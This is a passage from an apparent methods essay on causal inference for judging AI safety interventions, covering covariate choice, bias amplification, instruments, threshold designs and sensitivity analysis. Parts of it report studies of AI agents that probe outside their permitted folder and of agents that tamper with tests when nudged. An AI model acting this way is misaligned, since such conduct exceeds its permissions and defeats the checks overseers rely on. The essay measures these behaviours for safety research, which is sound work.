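After adjustment for the model, the task and the number of commands so far, the odds of probing were 1.96 times as high for agents that had been curious earlier in the task as for agents that had never been curious (95 percent confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55). This study concerns a behaviour rather than a safety intervention, because nobody decided which agents would be curious. It is still useful because its main covariate is a set of group indicators, the kind of covariate that amplified bias in the voting data.

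Agents on the same model started with fresh histories and did the same tasks in the same order, so differences between them must come largely from random sampling. But an agent makes many random draws during a task. An early draw might lead it to plan a thorough search of the system, and that plan could cause it both to open extra files and to look outside the folder. The plan would then be a hidden confounder, even though it arose by chance. In the refusal study, by contrast, the random draw decides the treatment directly, and the user reacts only afterwards.

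Model indicators cannot remove this confounding, because plans differ between agents on the same model. They do remove confounding from differences between models, such as a general tendency to explore. Suppose the model explains half the variance in curiosity, and the plan would bias a standardised linear estimate by 0.04. Adding model indicators doubles this bias to 0.08. If the bias from differences between models has the same sign, the indicators increase the total bias only if that bias was less than 0.04.

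I think the indicators probably help here. A model inclined to open unnecessary files is likely to look around elsewhere too, so the differences between models should cause substantial bias in the same direction as the plan does. In the earlier example, by contrast, countries' notice rates and harm rates were unrelated. Adjusting for the number of commands probably helps for a similar reason. An agent on its twentieth command has had more chances to open an extra file than one on its second, and agents may also be more likely to probe at some stages of a task than at others.

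Comparing the odds ratio with and without the indicators would not show whether they amplify bias, because an odds ratio can change even without confounding. For example, suppose that agents from two models are curious equally often, and that curiosity doubles the odds of probing in both. It raises the probability from 10 to 18.2 percent in one model and from 60 to 75 percent in the other. Averaging across the models gives probabilities of 35 and 46.6 percent, and an odds ratio of 1.62. Adding model indicators would raise the estimate to 2 without amplifying any bias. Differences in probability don't have this problem.

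Adding an indicator for each agent would remove stable differences between agents on the same model, which can develop because every agent keeps a notebook from task to task. But it would leave only variation within agents, where the plan for a particular task is likely to matter more, and the 90 agents that were never curious would provide no direct comparison. A record of each agent's plan, made before it opened any extra file, would be a better covariate because it would measure the hidden confounder.

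Jiang and Colditz warn that unmeasured confounding remains possible. The interval's lower limit is 1.08, so a small bias could account for the significant result. They estimate that, if the relationship is causal, preventing curiosity would avoid about 25 percent of probing events, and they suggest limiting the files an agent can open. If a plan to explore causes both behaviours, blocking the extra files would leave the plan in place and might not reduce probing. They rightly object that telling an agent to be curious would measure its obedience. Randomly removing the extra files from some agents' folders would avoid that objection and test the proposed restriction directly.

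## Choosing covariates and checking the choice

The table lists five rules for choosing covariates when an analyst can't run an experiment. It applies each rule to app version, Z, in the running example, where distress is hidden.

| Adjust for | What the analyst must know | Adjust for app version? |
|---|---|---|
| everything recorded before treatment | when each value was set | yes |
| common causes of treatment and outcome | whether each covariate affects the treatment and the outcome | no |
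| causes of either, except known instruments, plus proxies for hidden common causes | the same, and which covariates are instruments | no, if release records establish that it is an instrument |
| whatever predicts the treatment | when each value was set | yes |
| whatever predicts the outcome at equal treatment | when each value was set | yes |

Adjustment under any of these rules removes all the confounding only if the log contains enough covariates. Otherwise, the rules differ in how much they amplify the remaining bias.

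### Choosing covariates by what they cause

VanderWeele considers adjusting only for common causes too strict. Suppose distress leads to later harm only through a habit of late-night use, which the log records from the month before the notices. Adjusting for late-night use would remove the confounding that distress causes, even though late-night use doesn't affect the notices and so isn't a common cause. VanderWeele therefore recommends adjusting for every covariate that affects the treatment, the outcome or both. If some subset of the recorded covariates is enough to remove the confounding, this set is enough too. Adjusting for everything recorded before treatment has no such guarantee, because it can include a collider, such as an earlier complaint to support.

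VanderWeele adds that analysts should drop any covariate they know to be an instrument and include good proxies for hidden common causes. Known instruments may be rare, since the analyst has to know that the variable is connected with the outcome only through the treatment. The operator of an AI system is often better placed to know this than a medical researcher. If the operator's own code drew accounts at random for a release, and nothing else depended on the draw, the operator knows that the draw is an instrument. App version is harder to judge, and under VanderWeele's rule an analyst in doubt would keep it. That is a sensible default for a weak predictor of treatment, but keeping one as strong as Z means assuming, without knowing, that it meets the break-even condition.

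Medical records provide some evidence for adjusting for everything. *Adjusting for Indirectly Measured Confounding Using Large-Scale Propensity Score* describes a study in which researchers removed whole classes of covariates from a propensity model, then checked whether treated and untreated patients still had similar values of the removed variables. When they removed one type of variable, such as diagnoses, the many medications and procedures still in the model kept the removed variables balanced. The remaining covariates also balanced the cardiology variables when all of those were removed. Adjusting for demographic covariates alone did not achieve this balance.

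If a large set of covariates fully balances a hidden confounder, that confounder leaves no bias to amplify. But the removed variables were all things doctors record, and the information in medical records overlaps heavily. An operator could run the same test on a usage log by removing users' past harm scores and checking whether adjusting for the other columns still balances them. A good result would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the other columns may reflect intent less well than they reflect past behaviour.

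### Choosing covariates by what they predict

Analysts with hundreds of logged variables often let an algorithm choose which ones to adjust for. *Adaptive Sparsening and Smoothing of the Treatment Model for Longitudinal Causal Inference* cites a 2019 review in which 69 of 299 articles in epidemiology journals explicitly used data-driven selection.

*Variance reduction in randomised trials by inverse probability weighting* describes two approaches to choosing covariates. In Rubin's approach, analysts select predictors of the treatment without looking at the outcome, so they can't pick the covariates that give the answer they want. In the more recent approach, they select predictors of the outcome, whether or not these also predict the treatment.

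Selecting predictors of the treatment is the riskiest approach when some confounding is hidden, because it favours the covariates with the highest R², whether or not they cause any confounding. In the *Journal of Internal Medicine*, Stürmer and colleagues point out that causes of treatment unrelated to the outcome make non-experimental research possible. An algorithm that selects good predictors of treatment will include those causes, and adjusting for them removes the variation in treatment that they produce.

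In *Variable Selection for Propensity Score Models*, Brookhart, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2006) simulated a yes-or-no treatment with three covariates. One was a confounder, another affected only the outcome, and the third affected only the treatment. They estimated the effect with every combination of the three in the propensity model, using 1,000 datasets of 500 cases. The true effect was 0.5 on a log scale. The c statistic is the same measure as the AUC in the refusal study.

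| Covariates in the propensity model | c statistic | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.594 |
| treatment-only | 0.76 | 0.734 |
| confounder | 0.67 | −0.003 |
| confounder and outcome-only | 0.67 | −0.003 |
| all three | 0.82 | −0.006 |

The treatment-only covariate alone predicts treatment better than the confounder alone, yet adjusting for it alone gives the estimate with the largest bias in the table. It explains about 20 percent of the variance in treatment, which gives a linear amplification factor of 1.25, close to the observed 1.24. UNC's *Variability in Treatments & Variable Selection* (2022), a set of lecture slides, notes that the 2006 article's results contain an example of bias amplification but that the article did not discuss it.

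Brookhart and colleagues found that, with the confounder in the model, adding a covariate related only to the outcome reduced the variance of the estimate by about 30 percent. Adding a covariate related only to the treatment as well increased the variance by about 40 percent. They recommend always including covariates related to the outcome and warn against judging a propensity model by its c statistic.

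Adjusting for causes of the outcome is safer when analysts identify those causes from knowledge of the system, as *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* recommends, than when they look for statistical associations with the outcome. Hidden confounding makes an instrument predict the outcome among units that received the same treatment, so an algorithm can easily misclassify the instrument as a cause of the outcome.

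The outcome-adaptive lasso has this problem. It first fits a model of the outcome and records each covariate's coefficient, α. It then fits a propensity model that penalizes each covariate in proportion to 1/|α|^γ, where γ is greater than 1. Covariates with small outcome coefficients get large penalties and tend to drop out. If the log records every confounder, an instrument's outcome coefficient is close to zero in a large sample, so the method removes it.

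In the running example, though, app version (Z) has an outcome coefficient of −0.267 because distress is hidden. If Z is replaced by the moderation score M, which has a real effect of 0.4 on harm, the coefficient on M is only +0.133. With γ = 2, the penalty on M, a confounder, would be four times the penalty on Z, an instrument. The method would be more likely to drop M than Z, even though adjusting for M reduces the bias and adjusting for Z nearly triples it.

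A better algorithm can't tell instruments from confounders using the data alone, because an instrument with hidden confounding can produce the same data as an ordinary confounder without hidden confounding. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out that data alone cannot refute even the assumption that omitted variables cause no bias.

### Recent selection methods

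*Modeling Versus Balancing Approaches to Addressing Instrumental Variables in Weighting* (Choi and Brookhart, 2025) compared the outcome-adaptive lasso with two alternatives. Stable balancing weights make the covariates similar in both groups while keeping the weights as even as possible. Stable confounder selection ranks the covariates by their associations with treatment and outcome, then adds them in that order to find where the estimate stops changing.

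Including the instruments raised the mean squared error to 2.6 times that of the ideal covariate set in one setting with two strong instruments, 20 uncorrelated covariates and 500 cases. The lasso reduced this to 1.8 times, stable confounder selection to 2.1 and stable balancing weights to 1.4. Choi and Brookhart assume that the covariates include all confounders, and every method in this setting had almost no bias, so the comparison concerns precision. With hidden confounding, balancing weights could still amplify bias, because they balance the instruments along with the other covariates.

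Kwon and Steiner make the same assumption for double machine learning. Because the propensity model and the outcome model may select different covariates, they propose combining the two sets and refitting both models on the result. In their simulations, this consistently removed more confounding bias than keeping the sets separate. But the combined set includes every covariate that the propensity model selected for predicting treatment, so it will contain the strongest instruments even when some confounding is hidden.

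Rutsch, Magliacane and van der Pas (2025), in *Finite sample-optimal adjustment sets in linear Gaussian causal models*, allow the analyst to leave out confounders, because a biased but precise estimate can have a smaller expected squared error than an unbiased one. They still assume a known linear model in which every confounder is available.

Suppose the moderation score is the only confounder, with an effect of 0.8 on notices and 0.1 on harm. Omitting it causes a bias of 0.08, but adjusting for it multiplies the variance by almost 2.8. By their sample-size formula, omitting it gives the smaller expected squared error with fewer than about 280 users, which could matter for a rare intervention. In a log of a million users, the variance is negligible compared with the bias, so adjusting gives the smaller error.

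Rutsch and colleagues show that adding an instrument to the adjustment set always raises the expected squared error, whatever the sample size, even when the set omits confounders. In that case, the instrument can help predict the outcome, which by itself would make the estimate more precise, but the amplified bias always outweighs that gain.

### Comparing estimates with and without the covariate

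If the analyst knows that a covariate is an instrument, they can test for hidden confounding by comparing the estimates with and without it. Adjusting for an instrument removes no bias, so in a large log any clear change in the estimate means that hidden confounding is present. In the linear model, the change equals the unadjusted bias times R²/(1 − R²). In the running example, adjusting for Z moves the estimate by 0.213, which implies an unadjusted bias of 0.213 × 0.64/0.36 ≈ 0.38. The estimate without Z is the better of the two, although it is still biased.

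Agreement between the adjusted and unadjusted estimates rules out a large bias only if the instrument is strong. With an R² of 0.64, a change of no more than 0.01 limits the unadjusted bias to about 0.006. With an R² of 0.014, as in the fertility example, the same change is compatible with a bias of 0.70. If the treatment is binary, interactions between the instrument and the hidden confounder can also make the change small or reverse it, as in the cases worked by hand.

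An operator could create a strong instrument for this test by releasing a feature to randomly chosen accounts. The analyst would include a flag for those accounts in the test regression and leave it out of the main estimate.

If the covariate might be a confounder, the comparison is much harder to interpret. The estimate could change because adjustment removes the covariate's own bias, amplifies hidden bias, or unmasks bias that the covariate had offset. If the estimate does not change, the covariate could be harmless, or it could be a confounder at the break-even point. VanderWeele adds that an odds ratio can stay the same after adjustment for a real confounder because the removal of bias happens to offset a change that adjustment would cause even in a randomised trial.

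Trying many sets of covariates doesn't remove the ambiguity. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) examines the largest difference between a main estimate and the estimates from other specifications. Using that difference to judge hidden bias requires assuming that recorded variables are informative about unrecorded ones, which the data don't guarantee. If an analyst of the running example tried twenty specifications that all included app version, and the other covariates had little to do with notices or harm, every estimate would be close to +0.233 because all twenty would share the mistake of adjusting for app version.

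### Placebo outcomes

A placebo outcome can show which set of covariates leaves less bias, because any estimated effect on it is an error. For safety notices, the natural choice is each user's harm score from before the feature existed. The voting study used past turnout this way. Middleton and colleagues preferred this test to comparing results with the experiment's estimate for the 2006 election, which has sampling error.

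The placebo bias resembles the real bias only if the hidden confounder affects both outcomes about equally and changes little between the two periods. Suppose the correlation between a user's distress before the feature's release and during the month of the notices is only 0.5. If distress affects harm equally strongly in both periods, the placebo estimate is 0.06 without app version and 0.167 with it, while the real biases are 0.12 and 0.333. The placebo test understates the bias by half, but it correctly shows that adjusting for version multiplies the bias by 2.78. For a covariate that may be a confounder, the test's ranking of the estimates with and without it is reliable only if the covariate also affects both outcomes similarly.

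The placebo outcome also must not affect the treatment. This requirement is a serious problem for studies of safety interventions, because past harm often leads directly to present restrictions. Suppose a standard deviation of past harm raises the share of conversations with notices by 0.2, with everything else as before. The unadjusted placebo estimate rises from 0.06 to 0.26. If past harm has no further effect on later harm, the real bias rises only from 0.12 to 0.136, so the placebo test would greatly exaggerate the bias. Harm scores from before the period that the moderation system considers would be a better placebo outcome, but they are further from the outcome of interest.

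The most recent harm score before the feature's release may be the best available covariate, but an analyst who uses it as the placebo outcome can't adjust for it in the same regression. The placebo regression then lacks a covariate that the real analysis includes, so it may overstate the real analysis's bias. The analyst could instead use an older score as the placebo outcome and adjust for the recent one, but the recent score was measured after the placebo outcome and may be partly a result of it.

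A placebo estimate near zero is reassuring only if these conditions are plausible. If people start using an app for a new, harmful purpose just before they begin to see notices, their earlier scores will not reflect that purpose.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett developed measures of this for linear regression, and *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes them as recommended for routine reporting. The measures use the bias formula given earlier for double machine learning, with ρ equal to 1.

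The robustness value is the share, x, that a confounder would have to explain of the residual variance in both treatment and outcome to reduce the estimate to zero. Let r² be the share of the outcome's residual variance that the treatment explains, given the covariates, and let f² = r²/(1 − r²). The hidden bias equals the whole estimate when x²/(1 − x) = f², so

x = ½[√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²].

In the running example with app version in the regression, notices explain 1.97 percent of the outcome's residual variance. This gives f² = 0.0201 and

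x = ½[√(0.0004 + 0.0805) − 0.0201] = 0.132.

A confounder that explained 13.2 percent of the remaining variance in both notices and harm would reduce the estimate of +0.233 to zero. In Cinelli and Hazlett's extreme scenario, where the confounder explains all of the remaining variance in harm, it would need to explain only 1.97 percent of the remaining variance in notices, which equals r².

Without adjusting for app version, the robustness value is only 2.0 percent. Adjusting for this instrument therefore makes the estimate look far more robust while nearly tripling its bias. The next table repeats the calculation for instruments of different strength, with distress held fixed.

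| R² for notices | Estimate (true effect −0.10) | Distress's share of remaining variance in notices | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.02 | 9% | 2.0% |
| 0.25 | +0.06 | 12% | 5.1% |
| 0.50 | +0.14 | 18% | 9.5% |
| 0.64 | +0.23 | 25% | 13.2% |
| 0.80 | +0.50 | 45% | 20.5% |
| 0.90 | +1.10 | 90% | 31.0% |

The robustness value rises because the biased estimate moves further from zero. Distress also becomes stronger on the measure's scale, as it did in the bound for double machine learning. It explains 25 percent of the remaining variance in notices and 12 percent of that in harm, which is more than enough to produce the entire estimate. But the harmful effect would seem real to an analyst who assumed that no hidden cause explains more than 10 percent of the remaining variance in notices or 13 percent of that in harm, because both limits are below the robustness value of 13.2 percent.

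The analyst can avoid this mistake by starting from a limit on the share of total treatment variance that the hidden confounder explains, then dividing it by 1 − R². Here, 9 percent becomes 0.09/0.36, or 25 percent. This correction assumes that the hidden confounder is unrelated to the covariates. If they capture part of it, the share is smaller.

Analysts often judge these percentages by comparing the hidden confounder with a recorded covariate. *Sensitivity analysis via the proportion of unmeasured confounding* (2019) applies the method to right-heart catheters, which appeared to lower 30-day survival by 4.2 percentage points. The robustness value also happened to be 4.2 percent, but 1.7 percent would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. A hidden confounder twice as strong as a do-not-resuscitate order would be enough to make it insignificant.

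Such benchmarks suit amplification fairly well, because the analyst measures the recorded covariate's strength on the residual variance too. The choice of benchmark is hard to justify, and *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) lists the use of this kind of domain knowledge as an open problem. For distress, a past harm score would be a more convincing benchmark than account age.

### Rosenbaum's bound and the E-value

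Rosenbaum's bound applies to matched pairs in which only one user received the treatment. The analyst assumes that a hidden confounder could make one user's odds of treatment up to Γ times the other's, then finds the largest Γ at which the result would still hold. The refusal study's sensitivity values are of this kind.

Suppose that, among pairs in which exactly one user later makes a harmful request, that user had seen a notice in 60 percent of cases. If notices had no effect and there were no hidden confounding, we would expect 50 percent. A hidden confounder can raise this expected share to at most Γ/(1 + Γ), which equals 60 percent when Γ = 1.5. With a large number of pairs, the result therefore holds up to a Γ of about 1.5.

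As with the robustness value, matching on a predictor of treatment changes a confounder's strength on this scale. In the first helpline example worked by hand, distress multiplies the odds of a notice by 1.86 when the analyst ignores app version. Among users on the same version, the multiplier is 2.25 for recent versions and 2.67 for established ones. A Γ of 2 would therefore allow for distress in unmatched comparisons but not in pairs matched on version.

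The E-value is a similar measure for risk ratios. It is the smallest association that a hidden confounder would need with both treatment and outcome, after adjustment for the recorded covariates, to explain away the estimate. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

A risk ratio of 1.07 gives an E-value of 1.34, and a risk ratio of 1.155 gives 1.58.

Barrette, Higuera and Wherry (2024), in *Assessment of the E-value in the presence of bias amplification*, tested the measure in simulated data with one recorded confounder and several hidden ones. They varied the correlation between the recorded and hidden confounders and generated 1,000 datasets of 10,000 cases at each of ten levels. The true risk ratio was 1.07. Larger biases went with larger E-values, so the most biased estimates appeared the most robust. (The article prints 1 − RR in the formula where RR − 1 belongs.)

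This follows from the formula, since the E-value depends only on the estimate and any bias that raises the risk ratio also raises the E-value. Barrette and colleagues are right that an E-value can give false confidence, but their simulation is weaker evidence about amplification than the paper's title suggests. When the correlation was low, matching and weighting made the treated and untreated groups differ more in the hidden confounders, but the adjusted estimates were still less biased than the unadjusted ones because adjustment also removed the recorded confounder's bias. With no correlation, for example, the typical risk ratio was 1.110 without adjustment and 1.095 after matching.

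These measures test one estimate at a time, so an analyst can't use them to choose between two sets of covariates. Middleton and colleagues adapted a sensitivity plot for that purpose. Its axes are the hidden confounder's coefficients on treatment and outcome, and a dashed line separates the combinations where adding a group of covariates increases bias from those where it reduces bias. The plot also marks the coefficients of recorded covariates. An analyst can use these to judge which side of the line a plausible hidden confounder would fall on before deciding whether to include a covariate such as app version.

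## Using predictors of treatment instead of adjusting for them

Adjusting for app version, Z, is harmful because it discards variation in notices that is unrelated to distress. An analyst can instead estimate the effect from that variation alone. This method, called instrumental-variable estimation, produced the benchmarks in the class-size and fertility examples.

### Dividing one effect by another

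In the running example, a user whose version is one standard deviation longer established sees notices in a larger share of conversations, by 0.8 standard deviations, and has a later harm score that is 0.08 lower. If version affects harm only through notices, the extra notices must have caused the whole reduction. One unit of notices therefore changes harm by

−0.08/0.8 = −0.10,

which is the true effect. Distress biases neither number because it is unrelated to version. With a thousand users the standard error is about 0.040, slightly more than for the plain regression.

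The analyst can check that version predicts notices, but can't check that it affects harm only through them. If newer features in long-established versions raise harm directly by 0.02, the effect of Z on Y is −0.06 instead of −0.08, and the estimate is −0.06/0.8 = −0.075. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (Huang and McCartan, 2025) derives the general formula. The bias is the direct effect divided by the instrument's effect on the treatment, so the same direct effect causes more bias when the instrument is weaker.

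| Effect of version on notices | Estimate with a direct effect of 0.02 (truth −0.10) | Standard error, 1,000 users | Standard error, 1 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.075 | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| 0.4 | −0.05 | 0.08 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | +0.10 | 0.32 | 0.010 |

Once the effect of version on notices falls below about 0.16, the instrumental estimate is more biased than a regression that ignores version altogether.

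The formula also applies when the instrument is correlated with the hidden confounder. If version had a correlation of 0.05 with distress, the instrumental estimate would be off by about 0.025, far less than the regression estimate would be with or without version as a covariate. Huang and McCartan point out that this part of the bias is proportional to the hidden confounder's effect on the outcome, so instruments are least reliable when confounding is strongest.

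When the effect differs between users, the ratio gives more weight to users whose treatment responds more to the instrument. Suppose the release schedule moves notices by 1.2 for half the users and 0.4 for the rest, and that notices change harm by −0.16 in the responsive half and −0.04 in the other. The average effect is still −0.10, but the instrumental estimate is

(1.2 × −0.16 + 0.4 × −0.04)/(1.2 + 0.4) = −0.13.

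Users who never write anything that triggers a notice get no weight in the estimate. If the treatment is yes-or-no and the instrument never prevents anyone from being treated, the estimate is the average effect on people whose treatment the instrument changed.

Old experiments are a good source of instruments. Athey and colleagues note that large technology companies run thousands of experiments a year, and that random assignment to one version of an algorithm can serve as an instrument for a feature of the content it produces. A company that once tested a more cautious system prompt could use that assignment to study refusals. But the prompt probably also changed the tone of ordinary answers, giving it a direct effect on the outcome that doesn't pass through refusals. If the prompt raised the refusal rate by only two percentage points, the ratio would multiply that direct effect by fifty.

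### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

Many safety systems act when a classifier's score passes a fixed threshold. Cases just above and just below the threshold should be nearly alike, apart from the action. The threshold design therefore divides the jump in the outcome at the threshold by the jump in the probability of treatment. If crossing the threshold raised the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and lowered later violations by 0.06 per user, the estimated effect of a deletion would be 0.12 fewer later violations.

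In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) applied this design to 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold, and deleted those that scored above a higher threshold and warned their authors. The jumps in treatment at the thresholds were partial because user reports and other systems also affected what happened to a comment.

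Deleting a first-time offender's comment reduced the number of that user's comments that Facebook hid or deleted over the next week by 0.117 (95 percent interval 0.084 to 0.151), compared with an average of 0.23 for users just below the threshold. The user also posted about 4.6 fewer comments, compared with an average of 13 below the threshold. Over 28 days, the reduction in hidden or deleted comments was 0.19. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that people returned to posting but not to breaking rules. The return to posting is uncertain, because the 28-day estimate ranges from 10 fewer comments to 6 more. Hiding a comment had no detectable effect.

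As a placebo test, they repeated the analysis on the week before each comment and found no significant difference between first-time offenders above and below the deletion threshold. They also found no pile-up of scores just below the thresholds, which would have suggested that users were rewording comments to stay under them.

Rewording is a bigger worry in a chat app, where users can edit a refused message and retry within seconds. Persistent users would then be overrepresented just below the threshold. Using the score of each user's first attempt avoids this. The log has to include that original score, the threshold in force at the time and the action that followed, because a score recomputed with a newer classifier may fall on the other side of the threshold.

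The estimate applies only to borderline cases. That makes it useful to a company deciding whether to move the threshold slightly, but of little use for judging effects on the most dangerous requests. It also compares the intervention with whatever happens below the threshold. On Facebook that was usually hiding, so the study measured the effect of deletion compared with hiding.

### Comparing changes across a staged release

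Using app version as an instrument requires that users on different versions would have behaved alike without the notices. A before-and-after comparison across a staged release allows these users to differ, and requires only that their harm scores would have changed by the same amount without the notices.

Suppose one version gets notices in March and another doesn't. The average harm score falls from 0.30 to 0.26 on the first version and rises from 0.10 to 0.12 on the second. The first version's score has changed by −0.06 relative to the second's, and the permanent gap between the two cancels out of this difference. If notices on the first version rose by 0.6 standard deviations, the estimated effect is −0.06/0.6 = −0.10 per standard deviation.

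A before-and-after comparison is weaker without a second group. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) followed members of ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating community, before and after moderators removed one of their comments, and found that they broke fewer rules afterwards. But moderators tend to remove comments when someone is behaving unusually badly, and that behaviour would probably improve somewhat anyway. The study therefore also used delays in moderators' responses and again found fewer violations. A release date is less prone to this problem because no single user's behaviour triggers it.

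The staged design fails if harm was already trending differently in the groups, or if the update that added the notices also changed something else. It can also fail when every group eventually gets the feature. Suppose notices lower harm by 0.05 in their first month and by 0.10 from the second, and one version gets them in March and the other in April. Between March and April, harm falls by 0.05 on both versions, so the comparison shows no effect. Only groups that don't yet have the feature are safe comparisons.

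The log must contain the date each account actually received the feature, harm scores from several earlier months, and the version each user had before the release. Grouping users by their current version would mix the effect of notices with differences between users who chose to update and those who didn't.

### Weighting by recorded probabilities

If a system's choice is partly random and the log records the probability of each choice, an analyst can weight each outcome by one divided by the probability of what the user saw. Suppose a model receives 100 everyday requests and 100 worrying ones:

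| | Everyday | Worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a refusal | 20% | 80% |
| Later harm after a refusal | 5% | 45% |
| Later harm after an answer | 10% | 50% |

A refusal lowers harm by five points for both kinds of request. But in the raw data, harm follows 37 percent of refusals and 18 percent of answers, because most refusals go to worrying requests. With the weights, each of the 20 refused everyday requests counts five times and each of the 80 refused worrying ones counts 1.25 times, so both kinds contribute equally. The analyst doesn't need to know which requests were worrying to apply these weights. The weighted rates are 25 percent after a refusal and 30 percent after an answer, a difference of −5 points.

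Athey and colleagues propose logging one unshown reply and its relative probability. They show that only pairs with one refusal and one answer are then informative, and that keeping the other pairs shrinks the estimate towards zero. If 90 percent of pairs contained two answers or two refusals, the estimate would be a tenth of the true effect.

Very small probabilities are a problem because a user who had a 1 percent chance of the reply they saw counts a hundred times. Athey and colleagues recommend dropping such cases, but this changes which users the estimated effect applies to. When the log has no probabilities, the analyst can estimate them by replaying the request and counting refusals, but dividing by an estimated probability gives weights that are too large on average. For a reply with a 10 percent chance, 100 replays make the weight about 9 percent too high on average. It is better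 to replay the request until the kind of reply the user saw has appeared a fixed number of times, such as five. The total number of replays divided by five then gives a weight that is correct on average.

Replays work only if they match the original service. Athey and colleagues give a test for this. Among requests that the replays refuse 30 percent of the time, the live system should have refused about 30 percent. The method also fails when the original choice involved no randomness, for example when the logged alternative is the runner-up that a fixed ranking would never have shown.

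### Randomising interventions inside agent runs

An operator can randomise an intervention at each of the many decisions an AI agent makes during a task. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) did this on three benchmarks in *Knowing When to Intervene*. In two of them, each tool call the agent proposed, such as cancelling an order, was randomly assigned with equal probability to run directly or to go first to a stronger model for review. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it or ask for more information.

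An agent's plan can't influence the coin, whereas in the agent cohort discussed earlier, an unrecorded plan could cause both curiosity and probing. Nothing recorded before the toss predicts its result, so an analyst can adjust for the whole earlier history without amplifying bias.

| Benchmark | Task | Intervention | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench Retail | customer service | review of tool calls | 2,280 for each of two agents |
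| ToolSandbox | simulated phone | review of tool calls | 3,096 for each of two agents |
| ImpossibleBench | coding, sometimes with contradictory tests | note encouraging the agent to break the rules | 1,218 analysed, one agent |

In the retail tasks, reviewing either calls that looked up data or calls that changed it raised the success rate of the weaker agent, GPT-5 nano. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing look-ups had an average effect near zero, although reviewing look-ups of account details helped. On ToolSandbox, reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls to one tool that builds timestamps raised the score by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6), but the effect for the whole group of time and calculation tools was only 1.8 points (−0.2 to 3.8). Sawarni and colleagues examined 49 such groups without correcting for the number of comparisons. Two or three intervals would exclude zero by chance even if review did nothing,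 so the timestamp result needs a separate test.

The coding experiment measured vulnerability. A note encouraging the agent to tamper with the tests raised detected violations by 5.7 percentage points (2.3 to 9.2) when at least 80 percent of tests were passing, and by 0.3 points (−1.7 to 2.2) when fewer than half were. The note's effect was 9.4 points (2.9 to 15.9) after the fifth failed attempt and 3.3 points (0.6 to 6.1) after the first. The difference between the fifth and first attempts is less certain because the two intervals overlap widely.

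All these estimates assume that later interventions stay random. Estimating the effect of always reviewing one kind of call, and never any other, requires an additional model of how effects depend on the agent's history. Sawarni and colleagues checked this model by running nine such review policies directly, 456 times each. The model and the direct runs both showed gains for all nine, and the direct estimate fell inside the model's interval for eight. The agents were small models and the customers were simulated, so the effect sizes may not carry over to deployed systems.

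### What a holdout costs

In deployment, the closest equivalent is a holdout, a small random group from which the company withholds the intervention. If the intervention protects people, some people in the holdout will be harmed without it, and the company can estimate how many in advance.

Suppose 2 percent of users who would normally see a notice make a seriously harmful request if they see none. If the group receiving notices is much larger than the holdout, the holdout needs about 7.84 × 0.02 × 0.98/d² users to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a reduction in risk of d at the usual 5 percent significance level.

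| Notices reduce the risk from 2% to | Users in the holdout | Expected additional harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 1,500 | 15 |
| 1.8% | 38,400 | 77 |

Testing a strongly protective notice leads to fewer additional cases because its effect is easier to detect. It is acceptable to allow 15 additional rude messages to learn whether a notice works, but not 15 additional suicide attempts. If the notice is harmful, people in the holdout avoid that harm.

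Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also object that malicious users could exploit the randomisation. Someone who knew that 1 percent of accounts went unmoderated could open several hundred and look for an unmoderated one. And a company can't withhold a crisis referral that the law requires.

Several alternatives leave nobody without protection for long. A company that must release a feature gradually can randomise the order in which users receive it, which turns the staged release into an experiment and only delays the feature for some users. It can compare the standard notice with a stronger one, although this measures only what the stronger version adds. It can also randomise only the cases that score close to the threshold, where its classifier is least sure that the intervention is appropriate.

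For a voluntary feature, such as naming a trusted contact, the company can randomise an invitation and use it as an instrument. If the invitation raises enrolment by ten percentage points, the estimated effect of enrolling is ten times the difference in outcomes between invited and uninvited users. If the invitation also affects outcomes directly, perhaps by reminding people that help exists, the estimate includes ten times that direct effect.

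### Proxies for the hidden confounder

Proximal methods need two imperfect measures of the hidden confounder, but they don't need an instrument or any randomness in the treatment. The outcome proxy must be unrelated to the treatment except through the confounder. The treatment proxy may be related to the treatment, but must be unrelated to the outcome except through the treatment and the confounder. The errors in the two proxies must also be unrelated to each other.

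In the running example, let the outcome proxy S be a sentiment score for the previous month's messages, with a correlation of 0.5 with distress. Let the treatment proxy H measure how irregular a user's hours are, with a correlation of 0.6. Both are standardised, and neither affects notices or later harm. Adjusting for S and H in the ordinary way reduces the bias from 0.12 to 0.066. The proximal method removes the bias in two steps:

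1. Regress S on A and H, and keep the predicted values.
2. Regress Y on A and those predicted values.

Notices and irregular hours can predict sentiment only because all three reflect distress. The predicted values are therefore a linear function of the best prediction of distress, and the coefficient on A converges to −0.10.

Cobzaru, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Formulas for Violations of Proximal Identification Assumptions*, study what happens when the proxies share a cause other than the confounder. Shift workers might keep irregular hours and write brief, neutral messages without being more or less distressed than anyone else. Let κ be the covariance between S and H that shift work produces. In the running example the bias is then

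0.12 × κ/(0.273 + κ).

| κ | Bias of the proximal estimate |
|---|---|
| +0.10 | +0.03 |
| 0 | 0 |
| −0.10 | −0.07 |
| −0.20 | −0.33 |
| −0.25 | −1.30 |

The proximal estimate is always less biased than the unadjusted one if the additional cause links the proxies in the same direction as distress does, but its bias can grow without limit if the directions are opposite. Cobzaru and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a yes-or-no treatment and tentatively advise choosing proxies that are positively associated. However, proxies that are positively associated in the log can still make the estimate worse. At κ = −0.20, S and H have a correlation of +0.10, and the proximal estimate has nearly three times the bias of the unadjusted one.

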